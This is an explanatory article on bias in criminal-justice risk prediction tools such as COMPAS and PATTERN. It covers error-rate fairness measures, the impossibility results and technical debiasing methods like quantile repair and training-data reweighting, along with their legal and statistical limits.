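# Technical remedies for algorithmic bias in risk prediction: debiasing, audits, explainability and standards, and their limits

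## Risk scores and what it means for one to be biased

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a person or place is to have a given outcome, such as rearrest within two years. Judges consult such scores when deciding whom to hold before trial, police forces when deciding where to patrol, and welfare offices and hospitals when deciding which cases to look at first. A tool may wrongly flag more people in one group than in another as high risk, or it may overstate the risk of everyone in a group. Writers call both of these algorithmic bias. Most proposed remedies are technical. They alter the data or the model, inspect the model, explain its output or set rules for building it. Critics argue that the bias starts in policing, in poverty and in who gets to design the tools. Judging between these views requires knowing how a score is produced and what people measure when they find it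 biased.

### How records become a score

Developers build a risk score from records of people whose outcomes are already known. Each person's record contains predictors, such as age and past convictions, and a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. A statistical procedure finds the weights on the predictors that best fit the labels, and the model applies those weights to a new person's details to produce a score. The agency using the tool then picks a threshold and treats everyone who scores above it as high risk.

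The US federal prison system publishes enough about its risk tool, PATTERN, for readers to follow these steps in detail. Congress required such a tool in the First Step Act of 2018. PATTERN's label for general reoffending is any return to federal custody or any new arrest within three years of release, excluding most traffic offences. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) includes the full scorecard. On the men's general version, age adds from 0 points (over 60) to 35 (under 26), criminal history adds up to 40, and finishing prison programmes takes points off.

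For example, a 27-year-old man might have five criminal history points, no record of violence or escape, a clean disciplinary file, a high-school diploma and an untreated drug problem. He gets 28 points for age, 16 for criminal history and minus 2 for the diploma. His total of 42 puts him in the medium-risk band, which starts at 40. Completing residential drug treatment would lower his score to 38, which is low risk. Eligible prisoners earn up to 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of programming, and five more if they stay in the minimum or low band on both this tool and a companion tool for violent offences.

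US courts use pretrial tools to assess over one million defendants a year, according to Pollanen's *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026). These tools include the Public Safety Assessment, the most widely adopted modern one, and COMPAS, a commercial product. In September 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a dedicated office to run the First Step Act, including the calculation of time credits. The method is also used outside criminal justice. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2018) note that the same questions arise in mortgage lending, hiring, college admissions, child welfare and medical diagnosis.

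### Counting the errors

Some years later an evaluator can compare the flags with what happened. Everyone falls into one of four cells. True positives got a flag and had the outcome, and false positives got a flag but did not have it. False negatives had the outcome without a flag, and true negatives had neither. Together the cells make up a confusion matrix, and three ratios drawn from it carry most of the debate:

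- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flagged.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool failed to flag.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who did have the outcome.

When making a decision, a judge has only the tool's prediction and cannot know what the person will go on to do. Predictive value groups people by that prediction, while the two error rates group them by what they later did. Berk and colleagues therefore use the term "use error" for wrong predictions counted as a share of everyone who received the same prediction.

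Predictive value depends heavily on the base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome. Suppose 30 of 1,000 defendants would commit a violent felony if released, and a tool flags 40 per cent of those 30 and 10 per cent of everyone else. It flags 12 people correctly and 97 wrongly, so about 11 per cent of its flags are right. Current pretrial tools perform roughly like this. Pollanen estimates that they flag future violent offenders two to six times as often as other people. At a base rate of 3 per cent, a tool would have to flag them 32 times as often for even half its flags to be right. The problem is milder for more common outcomes, such as any new arrest. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not change when the outcome becomes rarer, so a tool with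 a respectable AUC can still have this problem.

Measures of group fairness require one or more such quantities to match across groups. Equalised odds means that false positive and false negative rates are the same in every group. Predictive parity means that flagged people have the outcome equally often in every group. Calibration extends this to every score, so that people who score 7, for example, are rearrested equally often whatever their group. Statistical parity means that the tool flags the same share of each group, or gives each group the same distribution of scores. Wu, Blume and Yeung point out in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) that even a flawless predictor would fail statistical parity wherever base rates differ.

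A tool can be calibrated without having predictive parity, and vice versa. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) traces the difference to how scores are distributed within each group. If most flagged people in one group score 9 or 10 and most in another score 5 or 6, the flag will be right more often in the first group, even though each score corresponds to the same likelihood of the outcome in both.

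Calibration does not show that a score is fair either. A designer can bias a calibrated score against a group by discarding information, which *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) links to redlining, the old practice of refusing credit by neighbourhood. If a lender gives every resident of a district the district's average default rate, the scores are calibrated, but reliable borrowers are rated as risky as everyone else who lives there. Someone who sees only the scores and the outcomes cannot detect this.

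### The COMPAS dispute

Most of this vocabulary reached a wider public through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe (now equivant). COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10, based partly on a questionnaire they answer when they are booked into jail. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains ProPublica's method. Reporters obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly for decisions on pretrial release, and matched them to county criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 as low. The reporters treated anything higher as a flag, because Northpointe's guide says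 that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies.

They had two years of follow-up for 7,214 people. The counts for the two largest groups were these:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, scored medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, scored medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |
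| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Of the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 805. Among white defendants it had flagged 349 of 1,488, about half the rate. The opposite mistake, a low score for someone who went on to a new arrest, was more common among white defendants. Even with a stricter threshold, counting only scores of 8 and above, ProPublica found that Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high rating.

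equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objected that the reporters' statistics did not account for the two groups' different base rates. It proposed predictive parity as the right test, and the last row of the table shows that COMPAS roughly met it. A flag was right 63 per cent of the time for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white ones, so a judge who read the flag the same way for both groups would have made only a small error. Other researchers found that COMPAS also passed a test of calibration by race.

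Both sides were right about the data. They calculated their figures from the same eight counts but divided them by different totals. Chouldechova reanalyzed the Broward County records and found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and had predictive parity at the thresholds anyone was likely to use, but had unequal error rates across the whole range of thresholds.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that an error in assembling the two-year sample inflated the share of people with a new arrest from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The base rates and predictive values in the table are therefore inaccurate too. The correction barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, which ProPublica's case mainly relied on.

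### What the impossibility results prove

Whether COMPAS could have satisfied both sides is a matter of algebra. Call the number of correct flags T and the number of false ones F. Predictive value is T divided by T + F, so the ratio of F to T must equal (1 − PPV)/PPV. T is also the number of people with the outcome multiplied by (1 − FNR). Put these together, divide F by the number of people without the outcome, and the result is the identity that Chouldechova uses, in which p is the base rate:

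FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, whose base rates are 50 and 30 per cent. In the first group, 500 people will have the outcome and the tool flags 300 of them. Since 60 per cent of its flags are right, it flags 500 people in total, 200 of them wrongly. That is 200 of the 500 people who would not have had the outcome, a false positive rate of 40 per cent. In the second group, the tool flags 180 of the 300 people who will have the outcome. It flags 300 people in total, 120 of them wrongly, so its false positive rate is 120 out of 700, or 17 per cent. The tool treats the groups identically by the maker's test, but by ProPublica's, people who would not have had the outcome are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the first group.

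Berk and colleagues start instead from equal error rates. In their invented parole data, half of 1,000 women fail on parole, and the false positive and false negative rates are both 40 per cent. For men, they double the number of failures and keep the same error rates. Predictions of failure are then wrong 40 per cent of the time for women but 25 per cent for men, while predictions of success are wrong 40 per cent of the time for women and 57 per cent for men. Retuning the men's predictions can lower the 57 per cent to 40, but it also halves the men's false negative rate, so men and women no longer have equal error rates.

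The general theorem applies to scores without any threshold. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) set three conditions. The score must be calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome must get the same average score in both groups, and so must people who do not have it. They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. A score can come close to meeting all three only when the data are close to one of those two cases. The proof does not depend on how the score is produced, so it also covers a judge's private estimate, and dropping the algorithm does not avoid the trade-off.

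In these results, the size of the gap in false positive rates depends on how much the groups' base rates differ and how accurate the tool is. If the second group in the worked example had a base rate of 45 per cent, its false positive rate would be 33 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the first group. If the tool were much better, with a predictive value of 0.9 and a false negative rate of 0.1, the original groups would have false positive rates of 10 and 4 per cent. The base rate in these formulas is the rate of recorded arrests, and the algebra is the same whether or not the records are accurate.

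The theorem does not justify any particular tool, either. PATTERN's error rates are lopsided in the same way as those of COMPAS. Among people released in the year to September 2019, the National Institute of Justice found that the men's general tool had a false positive rate of 41 per cent for Black men and 19 per cent for white men. The tool came into use only in 2020, so the reviewers worked out the scores from older records. The base rates, 50 and 43 per cent, are closer together than in Broward County. But PATTERN also fails the kind of test that the maker of COMPAS used. A flag was right for 66 per cent of Black men and 72 per cent of white men, and Black men were over 6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same score. When the institute's counts are put into the identity, the difference in base rates multiplies the false positive rate for Black men, relative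 to that for white men, by about 1.3. The flag's lower reliability for Black men multiplies it by another 1.3, and the lower rate of missed cases among them by 1.2. This calculation does not identify causes, but it shows that base rates alone do not produce the gap.

The errors also vary in direction. Black men were nearly 5 points *more* likely to have a new violent arrest than white men with the same score on the violence tool, and the general tool understated the risk of Native American men by over 12 points relative to white men.

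The mathematics does not settle which measure should take priority, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend one. There is a serious case against relying on false positive rates, because they depend on who else is in the group. Adding a thousand people of obviously low risk lowers the rate, even though the tool treats nobody differently. Goel and colleagues, whom the institute quotes on this point, hold that differences in these rates between groups often reveal more about the populations than about the algorithm. The argument on the other side concerns people who were never going to reoffend. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that if such people score higher on average in one group than in another, those in the higher-scoring group have done nothing to warrant it.

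The effect of a false positive depends on how the score is used. Chouldechova shows that when high-risk people receive stricter penalties, unequal error rates lead directly to unequal punishment of people who behave the same. Some agencies instead use scores to decide who gets extra support, where a false positive may benefit the person flagged. On this view, fairness is a social and ethical concept that no statistic can replace.

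### Where disparity can enter

A gap in any of these measures can have several causes, which call for different remedies. Some causes lie in the sample. Outcomes after release are known only for people who were released, so a pretrial tool's data contain no direct evidence about defendants whom judges kept in jail. Some groups also have too few cases to analyze. The PATTERN review covered 96 Asian women, one of whom had a new arrest for violence, and one case is too few to estimate an error rate.

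The label can mislead too. Most justice tools learn from arrests, which stand in for offending and also reflect where police look.

Predictors can produce unequal errors even when two groups behave the same way and the label is accurate. Pollanen gives an example with ten yes-or-no risk markers, such as earlier arrests or missed court dates. Both groups have a 3 per cent rate of violence, and the tool catches 62 per cent of future offenders in each. The only difference is that one group is policed more heavily, so its members who will not offend have each marker 35 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent in the other group. The false positive rate is 14.8 per cent in the heavily policed group and 1.1 per cent in the other, and the predictive value is 11 per cent and 64 per cent. The numbers are invented and the model is simple, so the direction of the effect matters more than its size.

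Designers and agencies also choose what to predict, where to put the threshold, how many false positives to accept for each case caught, and which version of a tool to use. Northpointe sold a version of COMPAS for women, but Broward County did not use it. ProPublica found that women rated high risk there reoffended at a rate of 47.5 per cent over two years, compared with 61.2 per cent for men with the same rating, so the label overstated the danger women posed. Such choices are sometimes easy to revise. The US Justice Department reduced PATTERN's racial impact by moving the tool's cut points, without changing the underlying model.

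Finally, groups may differ in their circumstances, and an accurate tool will reflect that. Berk and colleagues cite diabetes, which can be twice as common among Black, Hispanic and Native American people in the United States as among non-Hispanic white people. A good predictor of diabetes would flag people in the first three groups more often, and hiding the difference would help no one. Such a difference may still have unjust causes. Like unequal policing and unequal power over design, unequal living conditions are a structural source of disparity, meaning one that lies outside the algorithm.

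In practice these causes are hard to separate. A third of the white men in the PATTERN review had the lowest level of criminal history, compared with 12 per cent of the Black men. That gap could reflect differences in offending, policing, sentencing or all three. The National Institute of Justice accepts that it is often difficult or impossible to distinguish genuine differences from systemic bias in such data. It distinguishes two findings that people often confuse. Differential impact means that groups have different distributions of risk levels, which may or may not indicate bias. Differential prediction means that the same score corresponds to different rates of reoffending in different groups. The institute considers this a form of racial bias and its leading concern about the tool.

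### Tech-reformism and the four remedies

In *Predictive Algorithms in Justice Systems and the Limits of Tech-Reformism*, the criminologist Ugwudike (2022) uses the term tech-reformism for the attempt to cure algorithmic bias by improving the algorithm alone. It is a critic's term that the people who do this work do not apply to themselves. Ugwudike applies it only to remedies that concentrate on the technical problem and ignore structural sources of bias. The paper takes the COMPAS dispute as a leading example but misreports the rates. It gives 48 per cent as the false positive rate for Black people and 28 per cent as the false negative rate for white people. In ProPublica's tables, 48 per cent is the false negative rate for white defendants and 28 per cent is the false negative rate for Black defendants.

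Ugwudike names four remedies. Debiasing changes inputs, weights, labels or scores to reduce a chosen measure of group disparity. An algorithm audit is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria by its maker, a hired party or outsiders. Explainability techniques aim to show how a model gets from a person's data to a score, either by describing a complex model after it is built or by building one simple enough to read. Technical standards set common requirements for how makers design, test and document their tools.

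## Removing race and its correlates from the inputs

The simplest way to debias a risk score is to leave race out of it. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, surveyed the risk tools commonly used in US criminal justice and found that all of them already exclude race. The racial disparities behind the COMPAS dispute therefore arose without race as an input.

Developers can go further by adjusting the remaining predictors until these no longer reveal a person's race. Or they can do the opposite and put race into the model, so that a past arrest, for example, counts for less in a group that police arrest more readily. Both approaches require developers to know and use people's race.

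### Why omission fails

A predictor that correlates with race can serve as a proxy for race in a model. Suppose that half of defendants belong to group A, which has a rearrest rate of 50 per cent, and half to group B, which has a rate of 30 per cent. Half of all defendants have unstable housing, and housing makes no difference to rearrest within each group. But group A makes up 80 per cent of defendants with unstable housing and 20 per cent of those with stable housing.

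The rearrest rate is 46 per cent among people with unstable housing and 34 per cent among the rest. A model with housing as its only input will therefore add 12 points to the risk of anyone without a stable home, although housing does not predict rearrest within either group. Someone in group B with unstable housing gets a score of 46 per cent when the right figure is 30 per cent. Statisticians call this error omitted variable bias.

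Some tools also leave out education and socioeconomic status because these may stand in for race. However, Yang and Dobbie found that every commonly used input correlates with race in New York City's pretrial data, including the current charge and criminal history. Removing them all would leave nothing to predict with, and removing some may achieve little. When *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) compared methods on the COMPAS data, dropping the predictors related to race cut accuracy from 68 to 60 per cent and did not narrow the gap between the groups' average predictions (0.171 before, 0.185 after).

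Yang and Dobbie propose using race when fitting the model and removing its effect when scoring people. Their "colorblinding-inputs" method includes race in the fitting, which in the housing example gives housing a weight of zero. It then scores everyone as if they had the average value for race, so everyone gets 40 per cent. Their "minorities-as-whites" method fits the model only to white defendants and applies it to everyone. If group B is the white group, everyone gets 30 per cent. In New York, both methods substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained, compared with the usual algorithms.

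Under either method, two people with the same record get the same score. But if one group has more prior arrests, and prior arrests predict rearrest within each group, that group will still have a higher average score.

### Quantile repair

In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) set the stricter goal that nobody should be able to guess a person's group from the predictors. They start from US regulators' rule of thumb for employment cases, under which a selection procedure is suspect if it selects one group at less than 80 per cent of the rate of another.

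If a procedure is at this limit and selects 40 per cent of the minority and 50 per cent of the majority, an observer could guess that everyone selected belongs to the majority and everyone else to the minority. The guess would be wrong for 40 per cent of the minority and 50 per cent of the majority, an average error of 45 per cent. If the procedure selected more of the majority, it would break the rule and the error would be lower. So if every method of guessing group membership from the predictors has an average error above 45 per cent, no procedure based on them can break the rule when it selects 40 per cent of the minority. In general, the threshold is ½ − β/8, where β is the share of the minority selected.

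The repair raises this error to 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin. It ranks people within their own group on one predictor, such as a test score. At each rank it takes the median of the groups' values, which for two groups is the midpoint, and gives that value to everyone at that rank. In the paper's invented example, women average 550 on the SAT with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman two standard deviations above the women's average scores 750, a man two above the men's average scores 500, and the repair gives both 625. The order of people within each group does not change.

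A full repair may reduce accuracy, so the method also allows a partial one, which moves each value a fraction λ of the way to its fully repaired value, with λ between 0 and 1. When λ is 0.5, the man's score becomes 562.5 and the woman's becomes 687.5.

The same idea works for criminal records. In the invented example below, there are two groups of five people, and police have arrested members of group A more often. The adjustment finds the share of a person's group with no more arrests than that person, then looks up the arrest count at that position among all ten people.

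| Position in own group | Arrests, group A | Arrests, group B | Adjusted count, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Middle | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Fourth | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Highest | 9 | 5 | 9 |

Suppose one person in each of two groups has three arrests, and the agency adjusts arrest counts to remove their association with race. The model then receives a count of two for the person in group A and five for the person in group B. If heavier policing explains group A's longer records, the adjustment is sensible, because three arrests in that group are weaker evidence of offending. If the groups offend at different rates, it distorts two accurate records. In either case, the agency has to know a person's race to make the adjustment.

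### Johndrow and Lum's chain of models

Repairing predictors one at a time can leave race predictable from their combinations. Suppose the people with the most arrests are young in one racial group and old in the other. Age and arrests could each have the same distribution in both groups, yet a young person with many arrests would almost certainly belong to the first group.

Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, deal with this by adjusting the predictors in sequence. They used the Broward County records that ProPublica had collected, with six predictors, all of which were associated with race. The procedure runs as follows:

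1. Rank each person by age within their own race, and replace the age with the one at the same rank among all defendants.
2. Fit a regression that estimates the whole distribution of adult prior offences for people of a given race and adjusted age. Find where a person's count falls in that distribution, and replace it with the count at the same rank among all defendants.
3. Do the same for other juvenile charges, juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours and sex, in that order. Each regression includes race and every predictor already adjusted.

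In symbols, the adjusted value of predictor *j* is

x̃ⱼ = Fⱼ⁻¹( F(xⱼ | race, x̃₁, …, x̃ⱼ₋₁) )

The inner function gives the person's rank among comparable people, and Fⱼ⁻¹ turns that rank into a value from the pooled data. Each adjusted predictor is independent of race and of the adjusted predictors before it. The full set therefore has the same joint distribution for every race, and no model fitted to it can recover race. This holds only to the extent that the regressions are correct, so Johndrow and Lum advise against automating them.

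Counts need an extra step because many people share the same value. If 90 per cent of comparable people have no juvenile felonies, the method gives each of them a random rank between 0 and 0.9. Johndrow and Lum repeated the procedure 50 times and averaged the predictions so that no one's score would depend on a single draw. The method treats sex the same way, so a person's recorded sex can change from one version of the data to another.

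They then predicted rearrest within two years using a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. When race was merely omitted, far more Black defendants than others had a predicted risk above 50 per cent. After the adjustment, the distributions of scores by race were nearly identical. The AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71, and Northpointe had reported 0.70 for COMPAS on these data. An earlier version of the work, *A statistical framework for fair predictive algorithms* (Lum and Johndrow, 2016), reports 0.71 before and 0.72 after, so the difference is evidently too small to mean much. Most of the model's predictive power must come from differences between people of the same race, which the adjustment largely preserves.

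The errors changed more than the AUC did. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the results were these:

| | Black | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, race omitted | 24% | 13% | 12% |
| False positive rate, adjusted | 18% | 22% | 19% |
| Positive predictive value, race omitted | 71% | 67% | 66% |
| Positive predictive value, adjusted | 75% | 63% | 65% |

The adjustment narrowed the gap in false positive rates between groups, although white defendants now had the highest rate, but it widened the gap in predictive values. The flag was correct for 75 per cent of flagged Black defendants and 63 per cent of flagged white defendants. The adjusted score is therefore biased against white people by the test that COMPAS's maker proposed. Johndrow and Lum reject both that test and ProPublica's in this case because both treat rearrest as a fair record of reoffending.

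### Giving the model access to race

The opposite approach gives the algorithm access to race, because the same fact may predict risk differently in different groups. In 2020, Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp compared this approach with omitting race and with "blinding" its effects. They used a matched sample of 67,784 Black and white people under federal supervision, all assessed with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, the tool that federal probation officers use. The outcome they predicted was arrest for a violent crime.

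All three versions predicted about equally well, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.72. Their scores differed much more in their correlation with race, which ranged from 0.00 to 0.21. The version with access to race had the best calibration and the least imbalance in error rates. It was the best compromise of the three, but it did not remove the trade-off, because the impossibility results still apply to it.

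*Should Algorithms that Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, a philosophical paper that discusses this comparison, gives a plausible reason for the result. If unstable housing predicts reoffending better among white defendants than among Black ones, a model with access to race can count it for white defendants and ignore it for Black defendants. A model with one weight for everybody overstates the risk of Black defendants with unstable housing and understates that of white defendants in the same position.

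Some jurisdictions already apply this reasoning to sex. According to New America's *Designing Equitable Algorithms for Criminal Justice Reform*, they use separate assessments for women to avoid overstating their risk, as happened in Broward County.

### The dispute over using race openly

The main objection is that people with the same record should get the same score. *What is “Fair”?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes Stanford researchers who considered giving white defendants higher scores than equally risky Black defendants to answer ProPublica's criticism. They called this "a violation of the fundamental tenet of equal treatment". Wu and colleagues list a related complaint, "latent affirmative action", among the main criticisms of group fairness.

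The objection is strongest against a model that adjusts scores to reach a target. It is weaker against one that uses race to estimate each person's risk more accurately, because in that case the evidence suggests that people with equal records are not equally risky. But that defence depends on an accurate label. If arrests are a biased record of offending, a model with access to race may reproduce the bias more precisely.

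Under the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution, courts apply strict scrutiny to government policies that classify people by race, which means the government must show that the policy serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Classifications by sex must meet a lower but still demanding standard, which helps explain why separate tools for women are easier to defend.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that weighting inputs differently by race need not trigger strict scrutiny. Courts allow the census to record race because the effects on individuals are remote. They also allow police to act on a suspect description that includes race, because doing so does not generalise about a racial group. Hellman held that an algorithm that uses race only to decide which other facts to count resembles both cases.

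The paper on access to race rejects this argument with an example. Two defendants, one Black and one white, each have two past convictions for drug possession and six points from other factors. The algorithm adds two points per conviction for white defendants but only one for Black defendants, because police target Black people disproportionately for drug arrests. The Black defendant scores 8 and the white defendant scores 10, which is where the high-risk band starts. Race alone accounts for the difference in rating, so the paper concludes that its effect is direct. The algorithm also relies on a generalisation about how likely members of each race with a given record are to reoffend.

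The same paper nonetheless finds a moral case for separate weights, because they can lower the false positive rate in both groups, even if some individuals in each do worse. It also distinguishes risk scores from university admissions, since rating one defendant low-risk does not prevent another from getting the same rating. That distinction is weaker when scores are used to allocate something scarce, such as places in a treatment programme.

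Yang and Dobbie argue more broadly that using race to remove its influence serves the purpose of equal protection better than omitting race and leaving its proxies in place. In 2020 they found no precedent on how the constitutional rules apply to predictive algorithms, and they cited race-conscious university admissions as a recent policy that had survived strict scrutiny. In *Reprogramming Fairness*, Humerick (2020) modelled a proposal for sentencing algorithms on such admissions policies. The Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), so these proposals have lost their most useful precedent.

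An agency that uses a defendant's race when producing a score takes a serious legal risk. Quantile repair and Johndrow and Lum's chain carry this risk as much as separate weights do, because all of them treat identical records differently by race. Yang and Dobbie's two methods carry less risk because they use race only to fit the model, but a court could still object to that.

### Whether to assume equal risk

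Johndrow and Lum's method makes the distribution of predicted risk the same for every race. They defend this as the reasonable default when nobody can measure how much reoffending really differs by race. Their best evidence is that police arrest Black drug users at several times the rate of white users, although public health researchers estimate that the two groups use drugs at roughly the same rate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, add that Black people account for 29 per cent of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5 per cent of illegal drug users.

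This is good evidence that drug arrests are a poor guide to drug offences, but it does not establish that rates of burglary or assault are equal across racial groups. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, but also say that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist. Without such data, it is uncertain whether the rates differ and by how much.

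Another gap in the argument is that its evidence concerns the general population, whereas the scores apply to people police have already arrested. If police arrest Black people on weaker grounds, Black defendants may on average be *less* likely to reoffend than white defendants, and equal scores would still overstate Black defendants' risk. Johndrow and Lum also have to assume that arrests are an unbiased measure of reoffending among people of the same race, which they acknowledge may be false.

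Even so, their assumption can be more accurate than accepting the records. Suppose the records show rearrest rates of 50 per cent in one group and 40 per cent in another. If biased arrests account for 7 of those 10 points, the true gap is 3 points, so a score that assumes no gap is wrong by 3 points and one that accepts the records is wrong by 7. If bias accounts for only 2 points, the errors are 8 and 2. Assuming equality is closer to the truth whenever bias explains more than half of the recorded gap. That seems likely for drug offences, but for other crimes it needs separate evidence. An agency with a reasonable estimate of the bias could use a partial repair to try to remove only that share of the gap.

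### What fairness constraints cost

Making predictions fairer can reduce their accuracy, as critics often say, but recent estimates of the loss on the COMPAS data are mostly small. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested several models and found a loss of at most 3.5 percentage points, with one model becoming slightly more accurate. In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, a penalty for unequal predictions lowered accuracy from 68.1 to 67.8 per cent, but it only partly closed the gap between the groups' average predictions, from 0.171 to 0.132.

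Accuracy can fall much further on other data. On another data set in the post-processing study, three models each removed about 96 per cent of the gap in selection rates, but two lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy and the third lost 1. The choice of model can therefore matter as much as the constraint. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites research in which collecting more data or correcting for biased data improved both accuracy and fairness.

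Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report a far larger loss on COMPAS data. When they required statistical parity, accuracy fell by 31 per cent for Black defendants and by 5 per cent for everyone else. But the data set did not record who reoffended, so these accuracy figures appear to measure agreement with COMPAS's own ratings.

A second data set did include reoffending. The article's labels for the two kinds of error conflict with its explanation of them. If the explanation is right, the constrained model reduced wrongful high-risk ratings of Black defendants from 63 to 2 but increased wrongful low-risk ratings from 107 to 250. Among other defendants, wrongful high-risk ratings fell from 27 to 1 and wrongful low-risk ratings rose from 124 to 171. This suggests that the model reached parity by rating hardly anyone as high risk.

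Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that such losses are overstated because the measure of accuracy is biased. This criticism is fair, but it does not show that the true loss is zero. Without a better record of offending, nobody can tell how many of the 143 additional low-risk ratings of Black defendants were real mistakes.

Besides affecting accuracy, a requirement of equal predictive value can lead a decision-maker to treat one group more harshly. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) derived the best decision rule for the COMPAS data under this requirement. The rule detained white defendants whose predicted risk was above 27 per cent and non-white defendants whose risk was above 5 per cent, which meant almost all of the non-white defendants. Detaining many low-risk people lowers a group's predictive value, so harsher treatment can satisfy the requirement.

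Wu and colleagues propose a looser requirement that allows a small difference in false negative rates. Their method minimises a weighted total of errors within that limit. This makes a solution easier to find and can improve accuracy, but someone still has to choose the weights.

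## Reweighting training data and adjusting scores

Developers can also correct for disparity without changing the predictors. They can change how much each training record counts (pre-processing), build a fairness requirement into the training (in-processing), or adjust the finished model's scores and thresholds (post-processing). Amsterdam tried reweighting on live welfare applications, and researchers tested score adjustments on a Canadian college's past student records, but neither brought consistent improvements.

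### How reweighting works

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, start from the idea that in unbiased data, knowing a person's group would not help anyone guess the person's label. They give each training record the weight

w(a, y) = P(a) P(y) / P(a, y)

*a* is the person's group and *y* is the label. The numerator is the share of records that would have this group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually have both.

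Suppose an agency has records on two groups of 100 people, with a positive label for 60 people in group A and 30 in group B. Group A makes up half of the records, and 45 per cent of all labels are positive. If group and label were unrelated, positive records from group A would make up 22.5 per cent of the total. They actually make up 30 per cent, so each gets a weight of 22.5/30, or 0.75. The other weights follow in the same way:

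| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive records | 60 | 30 |
| Weight of each | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Weighted total | 45 | 45 |
| Negative records | 40 | 70 |
| Weight of each | 1.375 | 0.786 |
| Weighted total | 55 | 55 |

The training procedure multiplies the model's error on each record by that record's weight, so an error on a positive record from group B counts twice as much as one on a positive record from group A. Reweighting changes no labels or predictors, and the model does not need anyone's group as an input when it scores new people. Under US law, reweighting by race should therefore be less risky than methods that use a defendant's race to produce the score.

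Kamiran and Calders also tested more intrusive methods. "Massaging" changes the labels. In the example, it would relabel 15 positive records in group A as negative and 15 negative records in group B as positive, choosing the records whose labels are most doubtful according to a preliminary model. "Preferential sampling" duplicates some records and drops others, also starting with the most doubtful.

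They tested these methods on US census records of 48,842 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. A decision tree predicted high incomes for men 16.5 percentage points more often than for women. Leaving sex out of the inputs did not narrow the gap (16.7 points). Preferential sampling cut the gap to 3.3 points and lowered accuracy from 86.1 to 84.3 per cent. Reweighting performed reasonably but generally less well than massaging or preferential sampling.

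Balanced training data do not guarantee balanced predictions. Suppose the reweighted model in the example flags 70 per cent of positives and 30 per cent of negatives in both groups. Among the people it scores later, the base rates are still 60 per cent in group A and 30 per cent in group B, so it flags 54 per cent of group A and 42 per cent of group B.

The formula is also designed for only one kind of fairness, statistical parity. Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing classifiers*, derived a version for equal false negative rates. They found that no single set of weights works for equalised odds, because equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates require different weights.

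### Constraints during training and adjustments afterwards

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. In-processing changes that goal, most simply by adding a penalty:

total loss = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The developer chooses which gap to measure and sets λ, the weight of the penalty on that gap. A larger λ gives a smaller gap but usually a less accurate model. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) lists such penalties alongside adversarial debiasing. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) explains that adversarial debiasing adds a second model, trained to predict each person's group from the first model's predictions. Training then adjusts the first model so that its predictions reveal less about the group.

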